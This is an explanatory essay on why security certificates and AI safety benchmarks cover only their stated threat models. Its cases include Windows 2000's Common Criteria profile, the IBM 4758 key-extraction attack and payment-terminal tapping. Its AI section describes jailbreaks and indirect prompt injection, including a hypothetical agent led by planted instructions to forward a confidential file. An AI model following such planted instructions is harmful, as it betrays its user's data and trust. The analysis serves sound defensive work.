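# How safety certification of AI systems can cover the wrong attack surface

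## What a security certificate claims

A security certificate covers a product only against a written list of threats, so attackers can still break the product by a route that is not on the list.

Buyers such as government agencies have no practical way to examine the insides of a firewall or a router, so they rely on certificates based on a laboratory's examination. The principal international standard for this work is Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408). *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li et al., 2022) reports that by March 2021, 31 governmental organisations had agreed to recognise certificates issued under the standard, and 17 of them also issued certificates. In the United States, a vendor needs a Common Criteria certificate to sell many kinds of product for use in national security systems.

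An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence a system or take data from it. Examples include the casing of a payment terminal and the network protocols a router responds to. A threat model is a written statement of who might attack, by what routes, with what means and for what purpose. A certificate covers the wrong attack surface when the threat model behind it leaves out points that real attackers use.

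### How an evaluation proceeds

The vendor starts by writing a security target, a document that states what it claims for one product and under what assumptions. The claims cover the target of evaluation, which may be the whole product or a small part of it. Common Criteria (2022) gives the examples of a chip's cryptographic co-processor and a database application without its usual client software. Everything outside the target of evaluation, including the rest of the same product, counts as the operational environment.

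The argument in a security target follows a fixed order. Suppose the vendor lists the threat that someone will read confidential information in transit between A and B. The vendor then states an objective, that the product will keep this information confidential, and explains why meeting it counters the threat. Next, the vendor restates the objective as functional requirements, in standardised language precise enough for a laboratory to test. Separate assurance requirements specify how the laboratory should gain confidence that the product meets the functional requirements.

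Some objectives fall to the environment instead, and evaluators don't check these. One of the standard's own examples is "All administrative personnel do not behave maliciously". Evaluators take the vendor's assumptions as true. Common Criteria also treats the list of threats as "axiomatic", which means that the evaluation doesn't cover how the vendor arrived at it. Evaluators do examine the security target for internal consistency, and this can expose an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product. But this safeguard is weak. Ross Anderson, a security engineer who dealt with several disputes over evaluated products, points out that the criteria demand no evidence that a threat list corresponds to the real world. In his textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* (2008), he reports having seen a few threat lists that ignored published work on the relevant vulnerabilities.

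Vendors often base a product's security target on a protection profile, which is a reusable set of threats, assumptions and requirements for a category of products, such as firewalls or smartcards. Under the US scheme, the target's requirements must match the profile's one for one. Much of the rest of the world also uses evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which run from EAL1, where functional testing is enough, to EAL7, where the vendor must supply a formally verified design.

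The EAL grades how rigorously the laboratory examined the claims, whatever they were, though people easily mistake it for a security score. As Sun and colleagues note, it can therefore be used to rank two products only if their claims are the same. Anderson compared three protection profiles at the same level, EAL4 with additions. One profile, for the cards that German doctors and nurses use to log on to hospital systems, covered physical tampering and power analysis in detail. Another, written in 1999 for cash dispensers, omitted many problems that were already well documented.

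The laboratory then evaluates the device, a stage Patel (2026) describes in *SoK* from experience at an accredited US laboratory. The evaluator unboxes the device and follows the vendor's instructions to put it in the evaluated configuration, the exact version and settings to which the certificate will apply. Most of the testing then deliberately creates error conditions. For example, the evaluator might build a chain of digital certificates with one invalidated link, present it to the device, and check the captured network traffic to see whether the device rejects the chain, and for the right reason. The evaluator also searches public sources for known vulnerabilities and tries the attacks they suggest, up to an assumed level of attacker effort.

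The laboratory records its verdicts in a technical report and sends it to the national scheme, the body that oversees evaluations in its country and sets their rules. If the scheme accepts the work, it issues the certificate and publishes the security target with a short certification report. The laboratory's technical report stays private. The whole process routinely takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

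### What the certificate covers

According to Patel, a certificate claims only that an accredited laboratory used the standard method to examine a specific version of the product, in a specific configuration, against the requirements in its security target, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. It does not rule out vulnerabilities or cover features outside the target of evaluation, other settings, or the next software release. A vendor can therefore obtain a certificate for a product even if no evaluator examined its most-used features.

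Common Criteria warns against presenting the evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of the whole. Buyers must also confirm that the threats in the security target match their own, that their environment meets the stated conditions, and that their staff follow the vendor's guidance. If any of these checks fails, the buyer cannot rely on the assurance. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), keeps the general caution that an evaluation is meaningful only for the properties and methods it used. The Canadian Cyber Centre's public guidance, *Common Criteria*, goes further and disclaims any endorsement or warranty of the products certified under Canada's scheme.

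The documents state these limits, so a careful buyer could find them, but in procurement buyers go by the word "certified". Patel compares the certificate to a single bit of information because buyers rarely open the documents that qualify it. The schemes seem partly to blame, since public catalogues often list a product by name when the laboratory evaluated only a part of it.

### Where the schemes came from

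Security certification grew out of the military's need to keep classified information safe on computers that many people shared. In October 1967 the US Advanced Research Projects Agency organised a task force on the problem, which produced Ware's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), a report that at first went only to organisations with security clearance (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*). *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces most certification standards in banking back to that report, and Common Criteria descends from it at least in part. From 1985 to 2000 a US government centre evaluated products under the Orange Book, which had classes from C1 up to A1. The higher classes required products to enforce military rules about who may read what. The government ran these evaluations, paid for them and would itself rely on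 the results. They took two or three years, so approved products were usually a generation or two out of date. European governments then wrote their own criteria, ITSEC, under which licensed contractors did most of the work and the vendor paid. Common Criteria merged the American, European and Canadian schemes in the mid-1990s and kept the European arrangement. It also dropped the single security policy for everybody, and anyone may now propose a protection profile and have a laboratory evaluate it.

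That last change made the schemes usable for smartcards and much else, but it also moved the choice of threats into documents that the interested parties write. The Orange Book had problems with scope too. Windows NT earned a C2 rating only for workstations without disks. The National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) quotes a panelist who said of C2 ratings in general that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't."

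### Three ways to break a certified product

When someone breaks a certified product, either a claim in its security target was false and the evaluation missed it, the attack was outside those claims, or a claim that was true at certification later became false.

The ROCA vulnerability shows that a certificate's claim can be false. ROCA was a weakness in how certain chips generated encryption keys, and it made the keys practical to crack. Laboratories had certified some of these chips at high assurance levels, where the analysis is supposed to establish resistance to very capable attackers. The evaluators considered the right kind of attacker but missed an attack that such an attacker could carry out. Some misses like this are unavoidable because laboratories have procedures for finding known flaws but none that guarantees finding an unknown one.

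When an attack falls outside a certificate's claims, the evaluators may have made no mistake. The US government evaluated the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant processor for cryptographic keys, to the highest standard of physical protection under a related scheme. Attackers still broke it easily. Anderson explains that the evaluators had examined only the tamper-resistant platform, while the attackers also examined the software running on it. Operating systems such as Windows have held certificates for a workstation with no network connection or removable media. Windows 2000 is the best-known case of a certificate whose assumptions left out the likely attacker.

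Common Criteria defines a "residual vulnerability" as a weakness that nobody can exploit in the anticipated environment but that an attacker with more skill or resources than the vendor assumed could use. A product may have such weaknesses and still pass evaluation.

The exclusion can also happen in small steps. A vendor may declare that a company directory will handle log-ins, which makes log-in security an assumption instead of a claim that the laboratory tests. Patel observes that each such transfer can be reasonable, but enough of them leave the evaluation with little substance. Patel counts bad scoping among the failures that vendors can prevent on their own, and advises them to include only components for which somebody can produce evidence. This would spare vendors a stalled evaluation but do little for the customer, since the excluded components may be the ones an attacker would choose.

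A certificate's claims lapse because products and their settings change. In July 2026 the Cyber Centre announced that a critical vulnerability affected a certified line of Cisco routers. It told users to install a newer software version and added that this version had no Common Criteria certificate. To fix the vulnerability, owners had to run uncertified software.

The phrase "the wrong attack surface" refers chiefly to attacks outside the claims, but real cases often mix the three. The Cisco announcement is an example. The hole was in the certified version, so either the evaluation missed it or the claims did not cover it, and the repair then moved users to a version the certificate did not cover. A false claim can also become a missing one after certification. When someone finds a flaw in an evaluated product, Common Criteria allows the developer to fix the product or to rewrite the security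 target so that the flaw falls outside it. After either change, the old result may no longer be valid, and the developer needs a new evaluation to keep the assurance, but rewriting the target excludes the flaw without changing the product's code.

### AI agents, and the difference between testing and certifying

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model reads material and takes actions through tools. An agent asked to arrange a trip might read the user's e-mail, search the web and pay for a ticket.

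In a direct attack, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt meant to make the model break its rules. For example, the user might disguise a request for dangerous instructions as a scene from a novel.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the system later reads, such as a web page or an incoming message. The agent may follow them as if they came from its user, because the model receives both commands and data as text. The user is the victim here and may never see the planted instructions. Tools add to the exposure through tool channels, which are any routes by which a tool's description, output or permissions can carry or enlarge an attack.

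If a threat model names hostile users but omits hostile documents, the certificate's claims don't cover indirect prompt injection, however thoroughly the laboratory tests. The claims are also harder to write for machine-learning components. Patel points out that protection profiles are precise because they list items such as permitted protocol versions or key sizes, which the laboratory can check one by one. A machine-learning component's behaviour is a learned function with no such list behind it, and it changes whenever the developer retrains the model. People discover its typical failures by trial and error. Patel considers it an open question what a security requirement for even a simple classifier should specify.

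Evaluation, certification and audit are easily confused. Evaluation measures a system against defined criteria, as when a developer counts how often planted instructions take over its own agent. In certification, a body inspects the results of an evaluation and attests to them for others. Common Criteria treats certification as a separate process, outside the standard itself. An audit, as the term is mostly used for management standards, checks whether an organisation has the procedures it says it has and follows them. A company could pass an audit of its procedure for testing agents even if that procedure included only direct attacks.

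## Threat assumptions that leave out the likely attacker

A protection profile can exclude a threat from an evaluation through an assumption that the threat will not arise. The buyer then becomes responsible for dealing with it. Evaluators take the assumption as true, so they never test what happens to the product if the buyer neglects this responsibility or doesn't know about it.

### Windows 2000 and its cooperative users

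In October 2002, after a nearly three-year process, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4, with an addition for the way Microsoft repairs flaws. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) describes the US scheme's findings. A commercial laboratory had found that the system met every requirement in its security target and conformed to a profile written for general-purpose operating systems.

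That profile, the National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), replaced the Orange Book's C2 class and took over its 1985 requirements. It is meant for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security, not for buyers who face "determined attempts by hostile and well funded attackers".

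The profile lists no threats. Its objectives all derive from three policies taken from a Defense Department manual: only authorised users may enter the system, they may reach only the information they need to know, and they must answer for their actions. The profile only implies which attackers it leaves out, through seven assumptions about where the product will run. It matches each assumption to a duty for "those responsible" for the product.

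| What the profile assumes | The owner's matching duty |
|---|---|
| The computers stand in controlled facilities that keep unauthorised people out | Protect security-critical parts from physical attack |
| Nobody unauthorised physically modifies security-critical hardware or software | The same |
| All connections to peripheral devices stay inside those facilities | The same |
| At least one competent person manages the system | Deliver, install, manage and operate the product so that it stays secure |
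| Administrators are not careless, negligent or hostile, and they follow the documentation | The same |
| Every other system it communicates with has the same management and the same security policy | The same |
| Authorised users cooperate, in a benign environment | Make sure that users protect their passwords and other credentials |

The sixth assumption matters most for Windows. It places every machine that can exchange data with the certified one under the same management, which rules out strangers on the network. The profile also explicitly sets no requirements about whether to trust external systems or the links to them. The assumption comes close to requiring that buyers keep the computer off the internet, but their list of duties includes no such instruction. The matching duty is only a general one to install and manage the product properly. When Windows XP and Windows Server 2003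 received certificates against this profile, *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News*, on the security blog TaoSecurity, likewise inferred that the evaluated system should not be a publicly accessible server.

Assumptions can also excuse known flaws. The profile requires the developer to search for obvious vulnerabilities and show that nobody can exploit the ones it finds "in the intended environment". A flaw that only an outsider could reach might pass this test, because the intended environment contains no outsiders.

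The laboratory's tests included networked machines, whereas some other Windows evaluations examined an unconnected one. The evaluators set up a network with a domain controller (the server that manages log-ins for the whole network), a server and a workstation, along with a stand-alone server and workstation. They ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on all five and added their own tests where they thought its coverage was thin. They also took insiders more seriously than the profile did. The National Information Assurance Partnership repeats that the environment is "relatively benign", but warns that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to get round the controls. The certificate therefore gave real evidence about an employee with an account who tries to open a colleague's files, but very little about an attacker who has no account and is on a network that the owner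 does not manage.

Many owners of Windows 2000 faced that attacker. In July 2001, during the evaluation, the Code Red worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. In August 2003, the Blaster worm entered Windows 2000 and Windows XP machines through a network service that was on by default. Neither worm needed a password or a careless user. The evaluation also left out some of the functions that expose a server to strangers. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003), an article for Microsoft's resellers, lists e-mail services, web-based applications, firewall functions and Terminal Services, which lets people work on a machine remotely. It concludes that the certificate shows Windows 2000 to be "securable", not secure.

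Buyers were given a simpler account of the certification. Microsoft (2002) announced a certificate for "the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system". The claim was defensible because the security target went beyond the profile to include directory services and virtual private networks, but the announcement did not mention the assumption about a single management domain. The trade press simplified further. Fontana (2002), in *Windows 2000 gains government-based security certification*, wrote that the system "has been certified as secure" and that agencies could now use it in sensitive systems without a waiver. eWeek reported the claim that anyone running Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 had exactly the system that the laboratory evaluated, but the evaluated configuration also needed one further patch and a long list of settings. Microsoft's *The New Common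 Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* describes those settings as aimed at achieving certification and tells customers to test them thoroughly before use.

### Shapiro's criticism and a reply

The best-known criticism of the certificate is Jonathan Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. Shapiro worked on operating-system security at Johns Hopkins University, where he was building a research system that he hoped would do better. He paraphrased the profile's overview in colloquial English, beginning "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail" and going on to say that buyers should install software only if they fully trusted its developer.

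He first argues that an assurance level is worth nothing to a buyer whose requirements differ from those in the evaluation. If a customer needs a program that paints the screen black, a program that reliably paints it red could still earn EAL4. In his view, Microsoft had spent millions of dollars to show that Windows 2000 met an inadequate set of requirements. He acknowledged that those requirements formed the most complete operating-system profile then standardised, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better.

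His second argument concerns the level itself. He wrote that EAL4 means reviewers checked design documents against undemanding criteria, and that it did not require anyone to examine the software.

In the mailing-list discussion *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) also objected to the profile's statement that it suits "a moderate level of risk". He attributed the word "moderate" to a kind of grade inflation, in which people describe each assurance level as slightly more effective than it is because they fear that assurance will look impossibly hard. Another participant replied that businesses did consider EAL4 products good enough for serious use. Shapiro agreed that businesses thought so, but said they were wrong because attackers routinely broke into such systems.

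In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) replies that both critics and buyers overstate the assurance an EAL provides. He also corrects Shapiro on the examination of software, pointing out that the EAL4 evaluation method requires the laboratory to inspect samples of the source code until it is confident that the product can provide its stated security functions. Evaluators also visit the development site, repeat some of the developer's tests and search independently for vulnerabilities, although only to show that the product resists attackers of low potential. Jarvis argues that comparing products by EAL alone misuses the framework, because people need the security target to know what the laboratory examined.

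Jarvis concedes that the profile's requirements are not enough to protect a computer connected to the internet, but says that nobody had claimed they were and hopes that Microsoft had not. Microsoft's announcement did not make that claim, but it did advertise "real-world" scenarios to customers who used the internet.

Shapiro's mistake about source code therefore does not undermine his main argument, because more inspection would have raised confidence in the log-in and file-permission functions without adding the missing attacker to the threat assumptions. His paraphrase of the profile is fair about the internet but somewhat stretched about software. The profile says it does not fully address "malicious system development" personnel, a phrase that more naturally means the people who build the operating system than the makers of every program a customer might install.

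Jarvis's advice to read the security target is sound, but following it takes a lot of work. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier analysed the security targets of more than 1,800 products in *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* and found that on average only 14% of certified products conformed to any protection profile. Each product came with its own threats and assumptions, so a buyer comparing several products had to read each document separately. The Windows 2000 security target was 121 pages long.

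### Two smartcard profiles

A profile can list threats in detail and still miss the likely attacker. Anderson's *System Evaluation and Assurance* describes a profile from Eurosmart, a smartcard industry body, that dealt largely with keeping the chip's design confidential. It required contractors to sign non-disclosure agreements and companies to shred their waste. Most real attackers had no use for the design. They probed the chip to pick up signals directly from its circuits, or measured its power use as it computed and worked out secret keys from the pattern.

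Anderson suggests that companies protected less important things, including the secrecy of the chip layout, because probing was difficult to prevent. A laboratory could therefore devote an EAL4 evaluation to precautions that most attackers would never have to overcome.

The other case is a smartcard that signs electronic documents for its owner. Several European profiles set out what such a card must do to count as a secure signature device. The card cannot display a document, so the owner reads the text on a PC, and the PC sends the card the data to sign. A virus on the PC can display one contract and send the card another, which the card then signs with a genuine signature. Anderson considers this the main problem in the application and reports that the profiles excluded the PC because securing it was too hard.

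The exclusion moved the risk to the card's owner. A forged signature on paper binds nobody, but the card's owner could face a technically valid signature on a text they had never seen. Vendors were also pressing governments at the time to make businesses accept electronic signatures. Anderson thinks no sensible person would accept those terms, and electronic signatures did not catch on. The attacker only has to control what reaches the card, not defeat the card itself. Indirect prompt injection exploits an AI agent in much the same way.

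### Benchmarks in which the user is the attacker

AI developers and their customers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests that let people compare systems by score. Although a benchmark score is not a certificate, benchmark designers, like the writers of a profile, have to decide who the attacker is and what the attacker can access.

One of the most prominent examples is AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons offers as guidance for developers, purchasers, standards bodies and policymakers. Version 1.0 of the safety test sends a chat system more than 24,000 prompts in each language, half of them kept private so that developers cannot train on them. The prompts cover twelve kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Each test consists of one human prompt and one reply, and a group of AI models judges whether the reply is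 harmful. The grade depends mostly on a comparison with a reference system. A system graded "Good", for instance, gives between half and one and a half times as many violating replies as the reference.

This safety test uses ordinary prompts and needs no attacker, since an ordinary question can also draw a harmful answer. MLCommons added an attacker in its jailbreak benchmark. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* defines jailbreaks as "deliberate efforts by users to bypass safety guardrails". The benchmark's draft version, 0.5, grades a system on the ordinary prompts, then rewrites them using known jailbreak techniques and grades the system again. The difference between the two results is called the resilience gap. MLCommons reports that all 39 models it tested scored worse under attack than on the safety test.

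In February 2026 the consortium published a new method for the jailbreak benchmark, version 0.7, with a precise statement of scope. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, define the attacker as an outside user without special privileges who tries to get past a system's safety rules by manipulating a single input. The user may order the model to ignore its rules, reword or encode a forbidden request, or combine several instructions in one prompt. The method leaves out:

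- conversations of more than one turn, and attacks that use several languages;
- tampering with the model's training, and weaknesses in the computers it runs on;
- indirect prompt injection through tools or through documents that the system retrieves;
- attacks that work mainly by social engineering.

Maple and colleagues say they made these exclusions intentionally, to keep the tests controlled and reproducible. This is a good reason, because documents and tools would have added many more variables to control. Even with the narrow scope, they withheld comparative results because they could not yet tell whether the models judging the replies were equally reliable for every type of attack.

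Still, the benchmark's scope is much narrower than the setting in which MLCommons expects people to use the scores. The announcement (MLCommons, 2026) introduces the method by citing the move of language models into "safety-, security-, and compliance-critical environments", where many systems read documents that their users did not write. The benchmark's scope statement defers indirect injection to future versions without making anyone responsible for it in the meantime, whereas the Windows profile at least assigned each excluded threat to the owner.

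Even without the exclusions, a high score would be weak evidence about indirect injection, because AILuminate looks for hazards in the content of a reply. Suppose a planted instruction makes an agent forward a confidential file, and the agent then reports that it has sent the message. The report contains nothing violent, hateful or otherwise forbidden, so a judge trained to recognise dangerous content would have no grounds to flag it. The harm lies in what the agent did and whose instruction it followed. Measuring that requires a different kind of test, and researchers have built several for agents.

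FAR.AI, a research organisation, runs another current benchmark that treats the person seeking the model's help as the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four leading models under identical conditions. Each model's score is how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak it reliably into assisting with a chemical, biological or cyber attack.

The choice of attacker is right for that danger. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will probably ask for it, and the victims are other people. User-as-attacker tests also suit a chat product that has no tools and reads only what the user types, because the user's prompt is then nearly the whole attack surface. They allow comparisons between models under equal conditions, and the resilience gap reveals which systems behave well only when nobody is trying to mislead them. The Windows profile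 also suited a closed network with trusted administrators. In both cases, problems arise when a buyer applies the result to a system that strangers can reach. Both the Windows profile, which assumed friendly users, and the AI benchmarks, which assume hostile ones, leave out the outsider who has no account and gets in through the data the system receives.

MLCommons has begun work on a benchmark for agents that includes attackers at a late stage. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) proposes levels from R0 to R5 that an agent must climb in order for each task, such as booking flights. At R1 the agent must be able to do the task, at R2 it must stay within the task, and at R3 it must keep information confidential, accept the user's control and cope with unusual circumstances. R4 requires that people with bad intentions can neither misuse nor compromise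 the agent, which is broad enough to cover indirect injection. Version 0.1 does not yet include a test for this requirement.

The order saves effort, because a good benchmark is expensive to build and few people care whether an agent is secure if it cannot do its job. McGregor and colleagues also argue that an agent that fails the lower levels is unlikely to be secure anyway. By December 2025 they had considered four tasks and found no agent that had definitively qualified for testing at R1, so the ladder had produced no security results. Companies do not necessarily wait for such results before deploying agents. One of the paper's invented examples, a sales agent for car dealers, draws on a real incident in which a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a customer a Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar.

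## Certified components inside uncertified systems

Buyers rarely use a certified component on its own. A bank runs payment software on a certified processor, much as a company gives tools to an AI model that has done well on a safety benchmark. The component's guarantees hold only if its surroundings meet certain conditions, such as the processor's software never revealing its secret keys. If a condition goes unrecorded or unchecked, an attacker can break the system without breaking the component.

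In two well-documented cases from banking, researchers at the University of Cambridge extracted secrets from certified equipment even though its protective parts mostly worked as designed.

### The IBM 4758 and the software on it

The IBM 4758 was the leading commercial cryptographic processor of the early 2000s, according to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter in Anderson's textbook. It was a card for an ordinary server, with its own processor, memory and encryption circuits inside a sealed casing. Banks used it to protect their cash-machine networks. Staff could send it commands that used a secret key, such as one to check a customer's PIN, but could not see the key.

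Anyone opening the IBM 4758's casing had to get past tamper-detecting mesh, epoxy resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. If the card detected a break-in, it erased its secrets almost at once. Aluminium shielding and a power-supply filter also reduced the stray signals that an eavesdropper might use to work out what the processor was doing. Even the researchers who broke the card's software acknowledged on their University of Cambridge website, *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, that they knew of no physical attack on it.

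In November 1998 the 4758 received the first overall Level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-1, according to Dartmouth's *FIPS 140-1 Validation Certificates*. FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment, separate from Common Criteria, and Level 4 is its highest level.

The certificate covered the card's hardware but only part of its software. IBM's (1998) security policy for the evaluation divides the software into four layers. IBM submitted only Layers 0 and 1, which test the card, start it, and control what other software its owner can load. Customers add Layer 2, the operating system, and Layer 3, the application, after the card leaves the factory.

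IBM stopped there because it was selling a platform on which other companies could build anything from postal meters to digital media services, and it wanted them to be able to load software that IBM never saw. Once the platform was certified, a developer would need to have only the added software evaluated. IBM stated this condition openly, and the limit appears in the title of the official record for a later model, NIST's *IBM 4758-002 PCI Cryptographic Coprocessor (Miniboot Layers 0 and 1)*.

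A later IBM policy, for a successor to the 4758, guarantees only that if a message carries the signature of a particular application on an untampered card, either that application sent it or the application "gave away its key". The evaluation could establish which software was running, but not whether that software would protect its secrets.

The banks used IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), which ran in Layer 3, a layer the evaluation did not cover. Murdoch and colleagues point out that the CCA enforced the rules banks cared about, including one that no employee acting alone could obtain the most sensitive keys.

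### How one insider could take the keys

A key could leave the card only in encrypted form. To send a key to another bank, the card encrypted it under a second key, called an exporter key, whose value no single employee was supposed to know.

The basic cipher was DES, whose 56-bit keys were already short enough to find by trying every possibility. Banks therefore used a stronger form, triple DES, with a 112-bit key in two halves, L and R. It encrypts the data with L, decrypts the result with R, and encrypts again with L. If L and R differ, someone guessing the key has to get both halves right at once, which takes up to 2⁵⁶ × 2⁵⁶ = 2¹¹² trials, or about 5 × 10³³.

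If the key's two halves, L and R, are the same, the middle step undoes the first, and only an ordinary 56-bit encryption remains. Triple DES was designed this way so that new equipment could exchange data with old. Because equal halves weaken the encryption, the CCA's specification forbade exporting a full-strength key under a key that had them.

Bond (2001), in *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets*, found a way round this rule. The CCA labelled each half-key as a left half or a right half, but it kept no record of which halves belonged together. An insider could therefore take these steps:

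1. Have the card generate two keys with equal halves, (A, A) and (B, B).
2. Search for A and B separately on another computer. Each search takes at most 2⁵⁶ trials, so the two together take at most 2⁵⁷, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.
3. Swap halves to make the key (A, B), which the card accepts as full-strength.
4. Tell the card to export the bank's keys under (A, B), and decrypt them outside.

The insider never has to search for the bank's own keys. Because the CCA did not bind the two halves of a key together, the work needed to obtain a full-strength exporter key is the sum of two searches instead of their product, which reduces it by a factor of 2⁵⁵.

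Bond also found that the insider could speed up the search because the CCA set no limit on how many keys a user could generate. The insider could make 65,536 (2¹⁶) keys, encrypt the same test value under each, and compare every guess with all the results. With so many targets, the insider should find one key after about 2⁴⁰ trials and two after about 2⁴¹.

Clayton and Bond's *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes how they carried out this attack, which had existed only on paper, in a simulated bank. Their first problem was that the original plan needed three visits to the card, with a week to a month of searching between them, and an investigation after any visit could have exposed the thief. They avoided this by making each batch of keys from one unknown key combined with 16,384 known numbers. Finding any key in a batch then revealed all the others, so they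 could collect everything in a single ten-minute session and search afterwards.

For the search, Clayton and Bond programmed a $995 circuit board that tested about 33 million keys a second. At that rate, trying every 56-bit key would take 69 years, but with 16,384 target keys the board had an even chance of finding one within about 25 hours. The attack needed two such searches. Clayton and Bond ran it twice in 2001, and the searches took about 27 hours in total the first time and 32 hours the second. The attack was meant to obtain the kind of key that a bank uses to calculate PINs. A thief who had that key and a list of account numbers could work out customers' PINs, make fake cards and withdraw cash.

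Clayton and Bond also explain why a thief might prefer the security module to the bank's main computer. Banks log almost everything that happens on the main computer and keep copies of the logs at several sites, but they audited the commands to security modules poorly. The modules' output was encrypted, and the programmers who wrote the audit procedures might not have realised that it was worth stealing.

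IBM at first called the attack "infeasible in realistic system implementations", according to slides from the University of Cambridge. The attack required an insider with physical access to the card and permission to combine the parts of a key. But IBM had designed the CCA to stop insiders from acting alone, and this attack needed only one. Bond also notes that IBM relied on banks' own procedures to stop staff from tampering with key parts, but did not explain in its manual what those procedures should be.

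In February 2002 IBM released a corrected version of the software. According to the University of Cambridge website, the main change was that the person who checks a finished key can no longer alter it. The new version also blocked the export of full-strength keys under keys with equal halves. However, IBM let banks that upgraded for other reasons switch the fixes off, so the corrected software was safe only with the fixes left on.

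An evaluation of the CCA would probably have helped, but it is hard to know how much. While analysing the attack, IBM discovered that its code did not properly enforce the rule against exporting strong keys under weak ones, a flaw that made one stage of Clayton and Bond's work unnecessary. Evaluators who tested the software against its specification could have found that mistake. The unbound key halves would have been harder to catch, because the software followed its specification and evaluators would have had to notice that the specification was unsafe. Clayton and Bond found the same weakness in another CCA command only when they built the attack.

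### The Ware report's warning

The Ware report warned in 1970 about putting uncertified portions into a certified system. In a passage that Murdoch and colleagues quote, it expressed doubt that "tests can adequately establish the integrity of boundaries" between the two, and it advised more caution for more sensitive information. Murdoch and colleagues wrote in 2012 that there was still no general technique for reasoning about systems whose components differ in trustworthiness, although researchers had made progress with some components, such as cryptographic protocols.

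The Ware report also recommended certifying each installation as well as each design. Inspectors would confirm that the safeguards were working in the installed equipment and on its communication links, and that the organisation's procedures complemented them. FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certify only designs. According to Murdoch and colleagues, checks on whether an organisation operates a certified product appropriately are often an afterthought, and much less rigorous than the product's evaluation. To certify a bank's installation of the IBM 4758, inspectors would have had to ask what software it was running and which employees could combine key parts.

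Evaluators still draw boundaries in similar places. Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* covers a PC's hardware and start-up firmware but not its operating system or applications. This is reasonable because a platform's maker cannot answer for software it has never seen, but the buyer still needs separate evidence about that software.

### The paperclip and the card terminal

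One company made both the certified part of the 4758 and the uncertified software on it. Many more firms share responsibility for card payments.

Britain's Chip and PIN system follows EMV, a set of standards from Europay, MasterCard and Visa. A customer puts a card into a shop's terminal, or PIN entry device, and types a PIN, which the terminal sends to the card's chip to be checked. The chip also sends the card's details to the terminal, and in the 2000s these included a copy of the data on the magnetic strip. Someone who intercepted the PIN and the strip data could write the data onto a blank card and use it with the PIN at a cash machine that did not need a chip.

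To win Visa's approval, a terminal therefore had to meet at least one of four conditions:

- defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal;
- the terminal would detect the insertion of a PIN-stealing bug;
- inserting such a bug would take more than ten hours;
- inserting it would cost more than $25,000.

*Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined two of the most widely used payment terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, both approved by Visa. The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation against a Common Criteria protection profile that required it to resist PIN-tapping devices, although no national scheme had reviewed the result. The researchers bought the terminals online for under $20 each.

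Both terminals protected their own cryptographic keys fairly well. Opening the Ingenico's case released a switch that triggered the tamper response. One layer of its circuit board was a sensor mesh that detected drilling from behind, and other contacts detected the removal of the keypad panel. The Dione had no defence against drilling from behind, but its makers had embedded the keypad and main processor together in resin, which made it harder to capture key presses on their way to the processor.

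Neither design adequately protected the line between the card and the terminal, which carried unencrypted data. The Ingenico's rear compartment for optional expansion cards was not designed to be tamper-proof. From inside it, the researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a hole in the plastic to reach a one-millimetre hole in the circuit board that carried the card's signal. The mesh did not stop them because they did not need to drill through the board. The compartment had room for a small recorder, and the tap left no marks on the outside. On the Dione, they drilled a 0.8-millimetre hole in the back and inserted a four-centimetre needle.

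Attaching the tap took minutes with some practice. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson wrote in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* that the equipment to record and analyse the data cost a couple of hundred pounds. They also tapped a terminal in a London shop for a BBC programme, with the owner's consent, and captured a journalist's card details and PIN without triggering the tamper detection.

Part of this was a failure of evaluation. Visa's conditions and the Common Criteria profile both covered tapping the PIN line, and the terminals did not meet them, so the claim behind the approvals was false, not just narrow. But tapping that line was so useful to a thief only because of decisions other firms made.

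The EMV standards allowed terminals to send the PIN to the card unencrypted. British banks then chose cheap cards that could not handle an encrypted PIN, which Drimer and colleagues estimate saved them perhaps $1 per card over 70 million accounts. In 2002 Visa proposed giving the chip a different security code from the magnetic strip, so that data from the chip could not be used to make a fully correct copy of the strip. In February 2008 banks were still issuing cards whose chips held an exact copy of the strip's data, and they continued to accept the strip alone at some cash machines.

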